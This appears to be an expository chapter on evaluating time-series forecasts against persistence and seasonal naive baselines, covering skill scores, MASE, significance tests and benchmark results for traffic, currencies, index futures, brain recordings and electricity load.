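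Traffic sensors in most benchmarks behave alike. Martin and colleagues measured how much autocorrelation varies between nodes, relative to its typical size. The figure was below 0.1 for PEMS-BAY and four traffic-flow datasets, 0.22 for METR-LA and 0.41 for daily visits to Wikipedia pages about mathematics. Differences between nodes are therefore more likely to worsen a trained model's forecasts on the Wikipedia data than on most traffic data.

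### An experiment with simulated nodes

The experiment with artificial data by Martin and colleagues tested both of these problems under controlled conditions. They simulated the 50 nodes for 500 time steps with the equation

X(i,t) = a(i)X(i,t−1) + λ Σⱼ w(i,j)X(j,t−p) + ε(i,t).

Here a(i) is the effect of node i's own last value, w(i,j) is the weight of neighbour j, and λ = 0.7 scales the neighbours' combined effect, which arrives after p steps. The shocks ε have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each node has three neighbours, whose weights add up to 1.

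The experiment varied one feature at a time, with ten settings for each. The own-value coefficients a(i) averaged 0.5, and their range widened from 0.38–0.62 to 0.2–0.8. The neighbours' weights went from equal to very unequal (0.90, 0.05 and 0.05), and the delay p went from 1 to 10 steps. The graph and the random shocks stayed the same.

The task was to forecast the next value from the previous 12. Martin and colleagues describe eleven GNNs, though their results cover thirteen. They tuned each one separately for every setting and compared it with ARIMA models that used only a node's own past. Because they knew the true equation, they could also calculate the lowest possible error with and without the graph. The difference is the most that using the graph can reduce the error. Their score is a model's improvement over ARIMA as a percentage of that difference, so 0 means equal to ARIMA and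 a negative score means worse.

The clearest evidence comes from two small changes to T-GCN, a GNN that merges each node's own value with its neighbours'. One version added a separate path for the node's own value, which took 96 extra shared weights at a typical network width. The other added node-wise normalisation, which standardised each node's final features, then rescaled and shifted them by two learned numbers specific to that node. This took 100 extra weights in total. The table shows the average score over the ten settings, with the lowest in brackets.

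| | Growing differences between nodes | Increasingly unequal neighbour weights | Growing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-GCN | 61 (32) | 72 (53) | −133 (−216) |
| T-GCN with separate own-value path | 83 (61) | 84 (58) | 84 (60) |
| T-GCN with node-wise normalisation | 90 (80) | 75 (53) | −134 (−217) |

As the nodes became more different, the GNNs' scores generally fell. Node-wise normalisation prevented most of this drop in T-GCN, which supports the idea that shared weights were the cause. The normalisation made almost no difference when the delay grew.

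With a delay of one step, T-GCN scored 88. The latest values of the node and its neighbours both matter at that delay, so an average of them is useful. With a longer delay, the model needs the node's latest value and its neighbours' older ones, but the merged layer supplies only a mixture of the node's and neighbours' values at each time step. The separate path solved this problem. It also helped when the nodes differed, though less than node-wise normalisation did.

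The other GNNs followed a similar pattern as the delay grew. Three more models with merged layers averaged between −123 and −139, and a fourth, MPNN-LSTM, averaged 20. DCRNN and three others with separate paths averaged between 70 and 82. AGCRN also has a separate path, but it averaged −21.

These scores show that some GNNs use a node's past less well than a simple linear model does. Martin and colleagues did not score persistence here, so we can't tell how the GNNs compare with it. Persistence might have done poorly, since the own-value coefficients were around 0.5. Each setting also used only one simulated dataset, so part of the pattern could be due to chance.

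The description also contains an error. With an average a(i) of 0.5 and λ of 0.7, the simulated values would grow without limit, but the score's reference errors exist only for a stationary series. The discrepancy may come from a further coefficient for the neighbours' effect, which the paper's appendix mentions but the equation omits.

### Adding the last value to the output

A direct remedy is to add the last value to whatever the network produces:

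ŷ(T+h) = y(T) + f(h),

where f(h) is the network's output for horizon h. The network then has to learn only the departure from persistence, and an output of zero reproduces persistence exactly. The last value also bypasses the graph layers, so they can't blur it, and it carries any new level straight into the forecast.

In *It Is All Connected* (2023), Bentsen, Stenbro and colleagues used this method to forecast wind speed at 14 stations in the North Sea up to an hour ahead. They multiplied the network's output by a trainable number α, which started at zero, and then added the last reading, so training began from an exact persistence forecast. Only α could change at the first update, because multiplying by zero cancels the effect of every weight in the network. They report that this persistence connection sped up training and improved accuracy on the validation data, but they give no figures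 for the difference.

*ST-GFM* (Bohra and Vijay, 2026) uses a more flexible version in its traffic model, also called ST-GFM. The model adds a weighted sum of each sensor's last 12 readings to the network's output, with separate weights for each horizon. The weights start at 1 for the last reading and 0 for the others, but training can change all of them. The added term can therefore become a linear forecast from each sensor's own history, with the same weights for every sensor.

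A model that starts from persistence won't necessarily beat it. If the series is a random walk, the departures from the last value are noise, and any output other than zero adds its own square to the expected squared error. Bentsen and colleagues gave the same connection to a linear model that used only each station's own past. Its squared error in wind speed was 11 per cent lower than persistence's. But when they converted the forecasts into the energy output of a 5-megawatt turbine, the linear model's error was about 2 kilowatt-hours larger than persistence's for each hour forecast. The best graph model reduced the squared error in wind speed by 32 per cent, and its energy error was 39 kilowatt-hours smaller.

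A low error also doesn't show that the network in a model of this kind has learned anything, because the model would score as well as persistence even if the network had learned nothing. On PEMS-BAY at 15 minutes, Bohra and Vijay measured a mean absolute error of 1.30 miles per hour for persistence, and the published figure for DCRNN is 1.38. The two figures come from different code and data preparation, so they don't prove that persistence is better, but a model whose network added nothing to the last reading would have looked competitive.

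Bohra and Vijay scored ST-GFM and persistence with the same code and found that ST-GFM's error was 1.10, 16 per cent lower than persistence's. Training produced that improvement, but some of it may come from the reweighted past readings rather than the graph. Bohra and Vijay removed several other parts of the model to see how much each contributed, but they did not test it without the persistence term.

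## Scoring a model against persistence

ST-GFM's error on PEMS-BAY was 16 per cent lower than that of persistence. A figure of this kind is a skill score, the share of a reference forecast's error that a model removes:

skill = 1 − E(model)/E(reference).

E can be the MAE, the MSE or the RMSE, as long as it is the same for both forecasts. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast with the same error as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. The ratio on the right is the relative error.

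Theil's U usually means a model's RMSE divided by that of persistence. A model with U = 0.9 has a skill of 10 per cent measured by RMSE but 19 per cent measured by MSE, because the ratio of the MSEs is U². An older coefficient with the same name divides the RMSE by the sum of the root mean squares of the forecasts and the observations. For a stock index near 5,000 and an RMSE of around 50 points, this coefficient is about 0.005 whether or not the forecasts beat persistence.

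The safest way to score a model against persistence is to average each method's errors over the test set, then divide the model's average by persistence's. Dividing forecast by forecast fails whenever the value hasn't changed, because persistence's error is then zero. Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler (2006) point out in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that even without exact zeros, such ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance.

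Taking the arithmetic mean of error ratios over datasets can favour whichever model is the reference. If a model has half the reference's error on one dataset and twice its error on another, the mean ratio is 1.25, so the model looks 25 per cent worse. If the roles are swapped, the mean is still 1.25, but now the other model looks 25 per cent worse. The geometric mean is 1 either way. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use the geometric mean in *fev-bench* to combine 100 forecasting tasks, after limiting each ratio to between 0.01 and 100.

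### Mean absolute scaled error

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's MAE on the test data by

a = Σ |y(t) − y(t−m)| / (T − m),

where the sum runs over the training data from t = m+1 to T. With m = 1, a is the average error of one-step persistence forecasts on the training data. With m equal to the length of a cycle, it is the average error of the seasonal naive forecast. Unlike percentage errors, MASE also works for series that contain zeros or negative values.

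A model can have a MASE above 1 and still beat persistence, because the denominator is persistence's one-step error however far ahead the model forecasts. In the autoregression with φ = 0.98 and normally distributed shocks, persistence's error at twelve steps is 3.28 times its error at one step, so its MASE at that horizon is 3.28. The best possible forecast from the series' own history has a MASE of 3.10, which is 5.5 per cent lower.

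The opposite can happen when the test period is calmer than the training period. If the average one-step change was 2 miles per hour in training and is 1 in testing, persistence has a one-step MASE of 0.5. A model with a MASE of 0.7 then looks good but has an error 40 per cent larger than persistence's. We can avoid both mistakes by calculating persistence's MASE at the same horizon on the same test data. Dividing the model's MASE by persistence's gives the ordinary relative error, because the scaling factor *a* cancels out.

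### Averages over twelve horizons

A model can have a lower average error than persistence across all horizons and still do worse at the first few. In an invented example, persistence's MAE starts at 1.0 mile per hour and grows by 0.2 at each step, while the model's starts at 1.3 and grows by 0.1. The model has the higher error at the first three steps and the lower error from the fifth onward.

| Horizon | Persistence | Model | Skill |
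|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −30% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | −17% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −7% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 12 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 25% |
| Mean of all 12 | 2.10 | 1.85 | 12% |

A paper that gave only the last row would report a 12 per cent improvement, although the model is worse than persistence for the first 15 minutes. If we instead average the twelve relative errors, which weights every horizon equally, the improvement shrinks to 7 per cent. Using persistence for the first three steps and the model for the rest would lower the mean error from 1.85 to 1.80.

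The choice of horizons can also change which model looks best. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position: There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, compared four models on six datasets at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, leaving out one horizon at a time. TimeXer had the lowest average error when either the 96- or 192-step horizon was left out, the linear model DLinear when 336 was left out, and iTransformer when 720 was left out. TimeXer and iTransformer won by about 1 per cent or less, and DLinear by more.

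### Correlation and R²

Some papers report the correlation between forecasts and observations, or R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the observations. Both are high on the levels of a persistent series for any forecast that stays close to the last value. For a stationary series, the correlation between persistence forecasts and observations is ρ(h), and their R² is 2ρ(h) − 1. For one-step forecasts of the autoregression with φ = 0.98, these are 0.98 and 0.96.

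R² is a skill score, but its reference is the mean of the test data, which is easy to beat when a series wanders. Correlation has the further weakness of being unaffected by constant bias, so adding 500 points to every forecast of a stock index doesn't change the score.

In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500 over 966 trading days. Forecasts from five linear models and 24 neural network configurations had correlations with the outcomes between 0.9967 and 0.9972. These are high, but persistence had a correlation of 0.9973. Persistence also had a lower RMSE, at 53.16 index points, than the best of the 29 models, which averaged 53.97.

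A better check uses changes from the last value. Persistence predicts a change of zero, so its error is the observed change. A model's error in the change is the same as its error in the level. The MSE skill score against persistence is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the model's sum of squared errors to the sum of squared observed changes.

### Choosing the naive reference

A skill score can be high because the model is good or because the reference is poor. In the autoregression with φ = 0.98, always forecasting the mean gives a skill of 29 per cent against persistence at 60 steps, but zero against the historical average. Cycles cause the same problem. In the electricity example, persistence missed the evening peak by 8 megawatts, while the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats yesterday's reading, missed it by 4. A model that missed it by 6 would have a skill of 25 per cent against persistence,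 but −50 per cent against the seasonal naive forecast.

The fair reference is the strongest simple forecast at each horizon. On five-minute traffic data, this might be the last value for the first few steps, then damped persistence, and the average for that time of the week at long horizons. Researchers should choose the reference using training or validation data, because choosing the forecast with the lowest test error would bias the comparison in its favor. They should also report plain persistence, since others can reproduce it exactly.

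A seasonal reference also needs a sensible period. In *IND-Eval*, a set of 187 forecasting tasks on industrial data, Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026) set a seasonal period for the industrial sources only when a physical or calendar cycle applied across the whole task, fit within the input window, and appeared in the autocorrelation or the frequency spectrum. Otherwise they set the period m to 1, which turns the seasonal naive forecast into persistence. For example, a day of ten-second readings from a small power grid is 8,640 steps, which exceeds the input limit of 4,096, so they used persistence for those readings.

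### What current benchmarks divide by

GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks, divides a model's error on each task by that of the seasonal naive forecast. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, according to *t0* (2026), a report on a pretrained forecasting model. The best pretrained model it lists, TimesFM-3.0, has a MASE score of 0.667, which means its error is on average a third lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

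This score doesn't measure whether the model beats persistence. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) also scored persistence. On transport data, its percentage error was 1.48 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, and its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which assesses a whole predicted distribution, was 2.29 times as high. On sales data, the ratios were 0.999 and 0.935, so persistence was at least as good a reference.

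IND-Eval uses the same normalisation. Averaged over its nine data sources, the MASE of the last-value forecast is 1.217 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. The two forecasts are identical on five of the sources, which pulls the average towards 1. On the other four, the ratios are 1.28 for both the small power grid and electricity transformers, 1.74 for solar power and 2.05 for electricity use. The electricity-use figure includes daily and weekly tasks with m = 1, where the two forecasts are also identical. On the six hourly and 15-minute electricity tasks alone, the ratio works out at about 2.6.

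These ratios describe long forecasts. The shortest horizon for 15-minute electricity data is 48 steps, or 12 hours, so the ratios are of little use for judging predictions of the next reading. Ratios from different sources are also hard to compare because their reference forecasts can differ. On offshore drilling data, the best of three large pretrained models scored 0.899 against the last value. On electricity use, the best scored 0.680, but against yesterday's or last week's pattern where the data had a cycle.

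### Testing whether a difference could be chance

The standard test for a difference in accuracy is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each forecast time t, let d(t) be the model's squared error minus persistence's. With d̄ for the mean over n forecasts and c(k) for the autocovariance of d at lag k, the test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √([c(0) + 2c(1) + … + 2c(h−1)]/n).

If the two methods are equally accurate, the test statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5 per cent level. *Volatility forecasting with machine learning and intraday commonality* (2022) explains that the main assumption is that the loss differential d is stationary. The loss needn't be squared error. Franses (2015) shows in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that MASE also fits this framework, while various other measures do not.

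The autocovariances matter because multi-step forecasts overlap. Two one-hour forecasts made five minutes apart share eleven of their twelve future shocks. If the autocorrelation of d falls linearly to zero at lag 12, the variance of d̄ is twelve times what it would be for independent forecasts. Correcting for the overlap would then reduce a test statistic of 4 to 1.15.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that errors of ideal h-step forecasts are dependent only up to h − 1 steps apart, which is why the sum stops there. Real forecasts aren't ideal, and a morning of heavy congestion can affect d for hours, so more lags may be necessary. For small samples, *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) multiplies DM by

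√([n + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/n]/n)

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 60 monthly forecasts at a horizon of 12 months, this correction shrinks the statistic by 19 per cent.

Two methods can differ in accuracy even when a test finds no significant difference between them. Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts of ten copies of their best single-layer LSTM, a recurrent network, and compared this ensemble with persistence. The ensemble's RMSE was 53.90, and the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic was 1.35, with a p-value of 0.18. Dividing the mean difference in squared error, 79.5, by the DM statistic gives a standard error of about 59. Even with nearly four years of daily data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ensemble's mean squared error runs from roughly 1 per cent better than persistence to 7 per cent worse.

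Data from different sensors are also dependent, because one storm affects them all at once. Treating 207 sensors as 207 independent tests would greatly overstate the evidence. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) averages the loss differences over all series at each time, then tests the resulting series with Newey–West standard errors, which allow for autocorrelation.

#### The Clark–West test for nested models

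The Diebold–Mariano test runs into difficulty when persistence is a special case of the model, because estimating unneeded coefficients raises the larger model's expected error. Todd Clark and Kenneth West corrected for this in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*. Let g(t) be the model's forecast minus the persistence forecast. Their test adds g(t)² back to the model's advantage in squared error:

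f(t) = (persistence error)² − (model error)² + g(t)².

The algebra simplifies to f(t) = 2 × g(t) × (observed change), so the test measures whether the model's predicted changes tend to go in the same direction as the observed ones. The test is one-sided, and a mean of f significantly above zero is evidence that the model contains useful information. It needs the same correction for overlapping forecasts as the Diebold–Mariano test.

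A model can pass the Clark–West test and still forecast worse than persistence. Suppose persistence has an MSE of 1, the model has an MSE of 1.04, and g² averages 0.10. The mean of f is then 1 − 1.04 + 0.10 = 0.06. The model's predicted changes contain some information but are too large. Cutting them to 30 per cent of their size would reduce the MSE to 0.991. The Clark–West test is therefore suited to checking whether additional inputs help at all, while the skill score and the Diebold–Mariano test evaluate the forecasts as they stand. The theory behind the Clark–West test covers regressions with a modest number of estimated coefficients, so the test is only a rough guide for a large neural network.

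Neither test accounts for a search over many models. If a researcher tries twenty models and tests only the best, it may pass by luck. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes a test by White, later modified by Hansen, that accounts for the search by testing all the candidates against the benchmark together.

#### Block resampling

Resampling gives a confidence interval for the skill score. We cut the test period into blocks of consecutive forecast times, draw blocks at random with replacement until they add up to the original length, and recalculate the skill score. We repeat this a thousand times and take the middle 95 per cent of the scores as the interval. Each block must keep both methods' errors at all sensors and horizons together, so that resampling preserves the dependence between them.

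The method assumes that the series is stationary and that blocks are long enough to be nearly independent, which for traffic means at least a day. The METR-LA test set has almost 7,000 time steps, but they cover only 24 days, giving 24 daily blocks or three full weekly ones. An interval based on so few blocks is itself uncertain. GIFT-Eval uses test windows that share no target values, though neighbouring windows can still be correlated.

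Shchur and colleagues resample whole tasks instead of blocks of time, so their intervals show how much a ranking depends on which datasets are in the benchmark. They don't show whether a model's advantage on one dataset would hold in another month.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The model and the persistence baseline should forecast the same targets from the same starting times, and their errors should be in the original units. The targets must be real observations. Sitaula and Opitz warn that some stock forecasting studies smooth the test data before scoring, which they estimate can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 index points without improving the forecasts.

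Missing readings can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose a dataset stores them as zeros, traffic moves at 60 miles per hour, and 5 per cent of the last readings are missing. Persistence then forecasts a standstill in those cases, and its MAE rises from 1.3 to 4.2. Repeating the last valid reading avoids this error. But if gaps in the targets were filled by repeating earlier values, persistence gets those targets exactly right even though they were never measured. Interpolating across a gap can also put information from after the forecast time into the input. The safest rule is to fill inputs from the past only and leave missing targets out of every method's score.

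Rules for discarding test windows can have a similar effect. For most of their oil-well tasks, Haugland and colleagues dropped windows in which every sensor stayed almost flat through the end of the input and the whole forecast period. They documented the rule and applied it to all methods, but persistence is nearly perfect on such windows. A model's advantage over persistence on the remaining windows may therefore be larger than it would be in everyday use.

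Neural networks also vary from one training run to the next because their initial weights are random. Sitaula and Opitz trained each configuration 30 times. The average RMSE of their single-layer recurrent networks ranged from 56.16 to 58.79 index points across configurations, but the best of the 180 runs reached 52.99, just below persistence. Reporting only that run would have made the networks appear to beat persistence. Papers should give the mean and spread over several random seeds. That spread measures variation between training runs but doesn't show whether the result would hold in another test period.

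The new model and the baseline should also be tuned with equal effort. Brigato and colleagues reduced DLinear's squared error on a weather dataset by 15 per cent just by searching for better settings. A new model could easily appear to beat an untuned baseline by that much. Equal tuning matters most when the baseline is an own-history model, because persistence has no settings to tune.

Results on one or two datasets are weak evidence for a general claim. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 methods on different subsets of 13 datasets. By choosing four datasets to favour a particular method, they could make 46 per cent of the methods rank first.

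## Currencies, markets, electricity and brain activity: results on separate series

In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared standard economic models of exchange rates with a random walk, which forecasts no change. The models generally did no better, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of inputs such as money supplies and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work, in which some models beat the random walk, but mostly for particular currencies, horizons or periods.

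### Exchange rates

Agyekum and colleagues ran their own test on the monthly average price of a US dollar in Canadian dollars. They forecast one month ahead for the 18 months from December 2024 to May 2026, refitting each machine-learning model every month on all the earlier data.

| Method | RMSE (Canadian dollars) | Squared error relative to persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.0158 | 1.00 |
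| Linear regression | 0.0197 | 1.55 |
| Random forest | 0.0202 | 1.63 |
| AdaBoost | 0.0225 | 2.03 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0228 | 2.08 |
| XGBoost | 0.0235 | 2.21 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 0.0308 | 3.80 |

Every method had an average percentage error below 2 per cent, which the paper's scale rates as high accuracy. But the exchange rate typically moves by only about 1.5 per cent in a month, so any forecast that stays near the last value will get this rating.

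The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that linear regression significantly outperformed persistence, with a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 3.06. This can't be right, because under the paper's own formula the statistic is positive only if the regression's mean squared error is lower than persistence's, and it was 55 per cent higher. If only the sign is wrong, the test shows that persistence was significantly better.

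Estimation error explains part of the regression's loss. The regression had about 14 independent coefficients and started with 83 usable months of training data, so the p/n rule predicts a squared error about 17 per cent above the minimum. This excess error is usually larger for a series that behaves like a random walk. With only 18 test months, chance could also have had a large effect on the result.

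Persistence could have been stronger if it had used daily exchange rates. If daily rates follow a random walk, the last daily rate of a month predicts the next month's average with roughly half the squared error of that month's own average, which is already out of date by the end of the month. Neither persistence nor the trained models were given the daily rates.

A broader comparison, *Mind the naive forecast!* (2025), tested eight methods, from ARIMA and exponential smoothing to recurrent networks and a Transformer. None consistently beat persistence on volatile exchange rates and stock prices, but many beat it significantly on macroeconomic price indices, which are more predictable. The machine-learning models lost more accuracy on the volatile series than the statistical models did.

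Moosa (2013), cited in *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast* (2024), also found that as volatility rises, models' RMSE increases faster than that of the persistence forecast. Scaling alone could produce this result. If estimation error makes a model's RMSE 10 per cent higher than persistence's, doubling the size of every shock doubles both RMSEs and the gap between them.

### Index futures

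The most careful of these tests, in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026), covers much shorter horizons. It uses one-minute prices of futures on two US stock indices, the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500. The main test compares persistence with five networks pretrained on large collections of time series: Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex. The networks were used zero-shot, meaning without further training.

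Each network used the last 400 intervals to forecast the price change over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes. Upadhyay tried four forms of input: prices, one-minute returns, returns divided by recent volatility, and returns over intervals of equal trading volume instead of equal time. Five networks, four forms of input, four horizons and two markets made 160 combinations.

#### The locked evaluation

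Upadhyay used data from 2023 and 2024 for all development choices. The main test set ran from January 2025 to spring 2026 and covered 333 trading days for the Nasdaq futures and 316 for the S&P futures. Upadhyay froze the analysis plan on 2 November 2026, locked the final hypotheses and code early on 4 November, and opened the test set a few hours later. The timestamps come from local logs, not a public registry, so outsiders can't fully verify this sequence.

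A combination counted as a success if its mean absolute error was at least 0.5 per cent below persistence's and its 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely below persistence's error. None of the 160 combinations succeeded, and all 160 intervals lay entirely above persistence's error. The closest was Chronos-2 with one-minute returns as input, whose error at five minutes on the S&P futures was 0.7 per cent higher than persistence's. With prices as input, the networks' errors were 2 to 15 per cent higher than persistence's.

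The volume-based inputs did worst, with one error 139 times that of persistence. They required forecasts of hundreds of steps, far more than the networks normally produce. Hansen's test, which accounts for searching over many models, gave a p-value of 1.000 in both markets.

Some of the networks might have seen part of the test period in training, so Upadhyay added 39 trading days from September and October 2026, after all five had been released. Without the volume-based inputs, 120 combinations remained, and again none beat persistence.

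The networks forecast price moves even when there was nothing to predict, and on a random walk such forecasts only add to the expected error. Upadhyay randomised the signs of the real one-minute returns, which removes any information about direction, and the networks still forecast moves of about the same size. Shrinking the return-based forecasts by the best-fitting factor on the 2023–24 data brought the lowest errors to within about 0.4 per cent of the persistence baseline's error, so most of the excess error came from predicting moves that were too large.

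Even after pretraining on more than 12 billion financial records, the Kronos network had an error 72 per cent higher than persistence on the Nasdaq futures in 2023–24. The same kind of network trained from scratch on Nasdaq data had an error 10 per cent higher than persistence. Upadhyay also cites a 2026 study by Konat and Sarwas, in which four pretrained models failed to beat the random walk on 19 bond and currency series.

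#### Measures that suggested skill

The same forecasts looked good on several other measures. The correlation between predicted and actual prices was at least 0.9996 for every network, but it was even higher for persistence, as we would expect on the levels of a persistent series.

A less obvious problem with rank correlation within a day is that a simple rule can score higher than a forecasting model. For each day, Upadhyay ranked the forecasts made at different times, compared their order with that of the price changes that followed, and averaged the correlations over days. At 30 minutes, Kronos scored 0.188, while a rule that always predicts that the price will return to its average over the last 400 minutes scored 0.348. The same rule scored 0.604 at 120 minutes.

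The rule scores well on this measure even on a random walk. If a price is low compared with the rest of its day, one likely reason is that prices rose afterwards. A rule that predicts a rise from every low price will therefore seem to work within each day, although nobody knows the day's average until the day is over. With the signs of the real returns randomized, the rule still scored 0.331 at 30 minutes. When Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from all days together, the correlations disappeared, with Kronos scoring −0.032 and the rule −0.026.

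Moirai's volatility forecasts added nothing to a running average of recent volatility, although they looked like a more convincing success at first. At five minutes, Moirai beat HAR, a standard regression on past volatility, by 2.9 per cent on the Nasdaq futures and 1.9 per cent on the S&P futures, and it passed the planned significance test. But Upadhyay had already divided the input returns by the running average, which alone beat HAR by 4.5 and 3.2 per cent.

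Kronos also ranked next-day Nasdaq returns better than chance on the main test set, with a correlation of 0.116. Trading on the direction of its forecasts earned $4,682, compared with $13,587 for holding the contract. On later data, the correlation fell to −0.008.

#### Planted signals

Upadhyay planted a signal in the data to find out what the test could detect. The one-minute returns kept their sizes, but each now had the same sign as the previous one with a fixed probability, for example 80 per cent.

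At five minutes, the networks recovered part of this signal, with absolute errors 2 to 5 per cent below persistence's in 19 of 20 combinations. A forecast that used the true rule beat persistence by 7 per cent on the Nasdaq data and 9 per cent on the S&P data, and a linear model fitted to data from the same process beat it by about 6 per cent on both. Upadhyay repeated the test at 30 minutes with Chronos-2 and TiRex. These models' errors were 7 to 12 per cent above persistence's, while the true rule beat persistence by about 1 per cent.

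Most of the signal is gone by 30 minutes because the correlation between the signs of returns k minutes apart is 0.6ᵏ. The predictable part of the price change therefore stops growing after a few minutes, while the unpredictable part keeps accumulating. If all one-minute moves were the same size, the best forecast's RMSE would be 7.6 per cent lower than that of persistence at five minutes and 1.0 per cent lower at 30. These figures are close to the gains Upadhyay measured for the true rule.

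The test can't rule out weak signals, because even the true rule rarely passed the detection criteria when the probability of repeating a sign was below about 60 per cent. A profitable strategy also remains possible, because for 60 per cent of the Nasdaq combinations, the confidence interval for the average gain from trading on the forecasts included values above the trading cost.

### Brain activity

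Persistence does much worse on the recordings of mouse cortex from Lu and colleagues. These series passed standard tests for stationarity, so a model can improve on persistence by predicting a return to their stable mean. The recordings cover five sessions of about 25 minutes each, with 35 readings per second from four brain regions. Lu and colleagues compared 12 models with two baselines, persistence and the average of past activity.

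The forecasts covered the next 18, 35 and 70 readings, or about 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. Persistence and the past average scored about the same at the two shorter lengths, but the average was better over two seconds. The trained models beat both at every length, although the Theta method, which combines a trend with exponential smoothing, was only slightly ahead.

Linear autoregression was a strong competitor. The three networks that consistently improved on it at all three lengths were PatchTST, TiDE and a version of Chronos that Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned on the recordings. Chronos and Moirai did poorly without fine-tuning, probably because brain activity differs from the energy, retail and economic series on which they were pretrained.

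Lu and colleagues also plotted the error at each step. The autoregression's error rose above 95 per cent of the past average's error after 1.28 seconds, and PatchTST's did so after 1.80 seconds. Lu and colleagues judge the forecasts most reliable within one second and possibly informative up to about 1.5 seconds. Beyond that, PatchTST did no better than the mean and spread of the training data.

The main score assessed predicted ranges as well as the central forecast, which puts persistence at a further disadvantage. Persistence's range followed the random-walk formula, widening with the square root of the horizon, whereas the spread of a stationary series stops growing. After two seconds, the range was more than eight times as wide as at the first step. Absolute errors, which depend only on the central forecast, showed a similar pattern, so the range can't fully explain persistence's disadvantage.

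### Electricity load

Trained models can learn much more from French electricity demand. In *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*, Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026) forecast the next day's demand in 12 regions at half-hour intervals. They trained on data from 2015–2017, used 2018 to choose settings and tested on 2019. They ran a similar test on 500 local feeders in the UK, but with only nine days of training data and four days of test data.

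The baseline labelled "persistence" repeats the value from the same half-hour one or seven days earlier, so it is a seasonal naive forecast that already includes the daily cycle. The table gives the RMSE for total demand across all regions or feeders.

| Method | France (MW) | UK feeders (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Same half-hour yesterday | 4,507 | 272.1 |
| Same half-hour last week | 4,656 | 283.6 |
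| Chronos-Bolt, zero-shot, past demand only | 2,408 | 237.4 |
| t0-gamma, zero-shot | 1,724 | 144.6 |
| XGBoost, one model per region or feeder | 913 | 288.0 |
| XGBoost, one pooled model | 859 | 263.5 |
| Neural network, one per region or feeder | 922 | 325.2 |
| Neural network, shared | 937 | 236.5 |

On the French data, the pooled XGBoost model had a skill of 81 per cent against a forecast that repeats yesterday's values. Repeating yesterday fails when a working day follows a weekend, and repeating last week fails when the weather has changed. Chronos-Bolt cut the error by 47 per cent using only past demand, whereas XGBoost also had calendar and weather data.

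The models received the observed weather for the day they were forecasting, whereas a real operator would have only a weather forecast. A companion benchmark, *GraphToolbox* (2026), points out that using observed weather lowers the errors of all the models that use weather. The skill of 81 per cent is therefore too optimistic for forecasting in practice.

*GraphToolbox* also covers net load, which is demand minus wind and solar generation. Using yesterday's values as the forecast gave an error of 5,636 MW, while pooled XGBoost gave 1,757 MW, a skill of 69 per cent. Both errors are larger than for demand alone because wind and solar output changes with the weather.

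The UK results show how much the French models depended on their long training record. With nine days of data, each feeder provided only about eight examples of one day followed by the next, far fewer than the 48 past readings that each model took as input. XGBoost models and neural networks trained separately for each feeder both did worse than repeating yesterday's values. Pooling the feeders gave the models hundreds of times as many examples, and both methods then had lower error than repeating yesterday's values. Sharing weights across feeders also accounts for most of the graph networks' advantage over separate models on this data.

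Even the pooled models were not clearly better than repeating yesterday's values. Repeating them gave an average percentage error of 6.0 per cent, compared with 6.6 for the shared neural network and 7.7 for pooled XGBoost. With only four test days, one unusual day could change the order.

### Thirty datasets

A method that works well on electricity demand may fail on bond yields or exchange rates, as the US Office of Financial Research notes in *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026). Jerome and Simon compared pretrained networks with classical methods on 30 datasets that include both kinds of series. Their naive forecast is again the seasonal one.

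Without fine-tuning, five of the six pretrained networks had a lower average error than the seasonal naive forecast. Their average MASE ranged from 0.88 for the smaller Chronos-Bolt model to 1.24 for the smallest Moirai model, compared with 1.41 for the naive forecast. The sixth network, Lag-Llama, was worse, at 1.53. A few datasets with large errors dominate these averages, so counting wins is more informative. The best pretrained network beat all four classical methods, each trained on the full training set, on 18 of the 30 datasets.

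The seasonal naive forecast was the best of the four classical methods on seven datasets. It also beat every pretrained network on four of those.

| Dataset | Forecast length | Seasonal naive MASE | Best pretrained network MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 30 days | 1.615 | 1.742 |
| Weather | 5 days | 0.963 | 1.061 |
| Solar power | 10 hours | 1.133 | 1.339 |
| Monthly tourism | 24 months | 1.108 | 1.364 |
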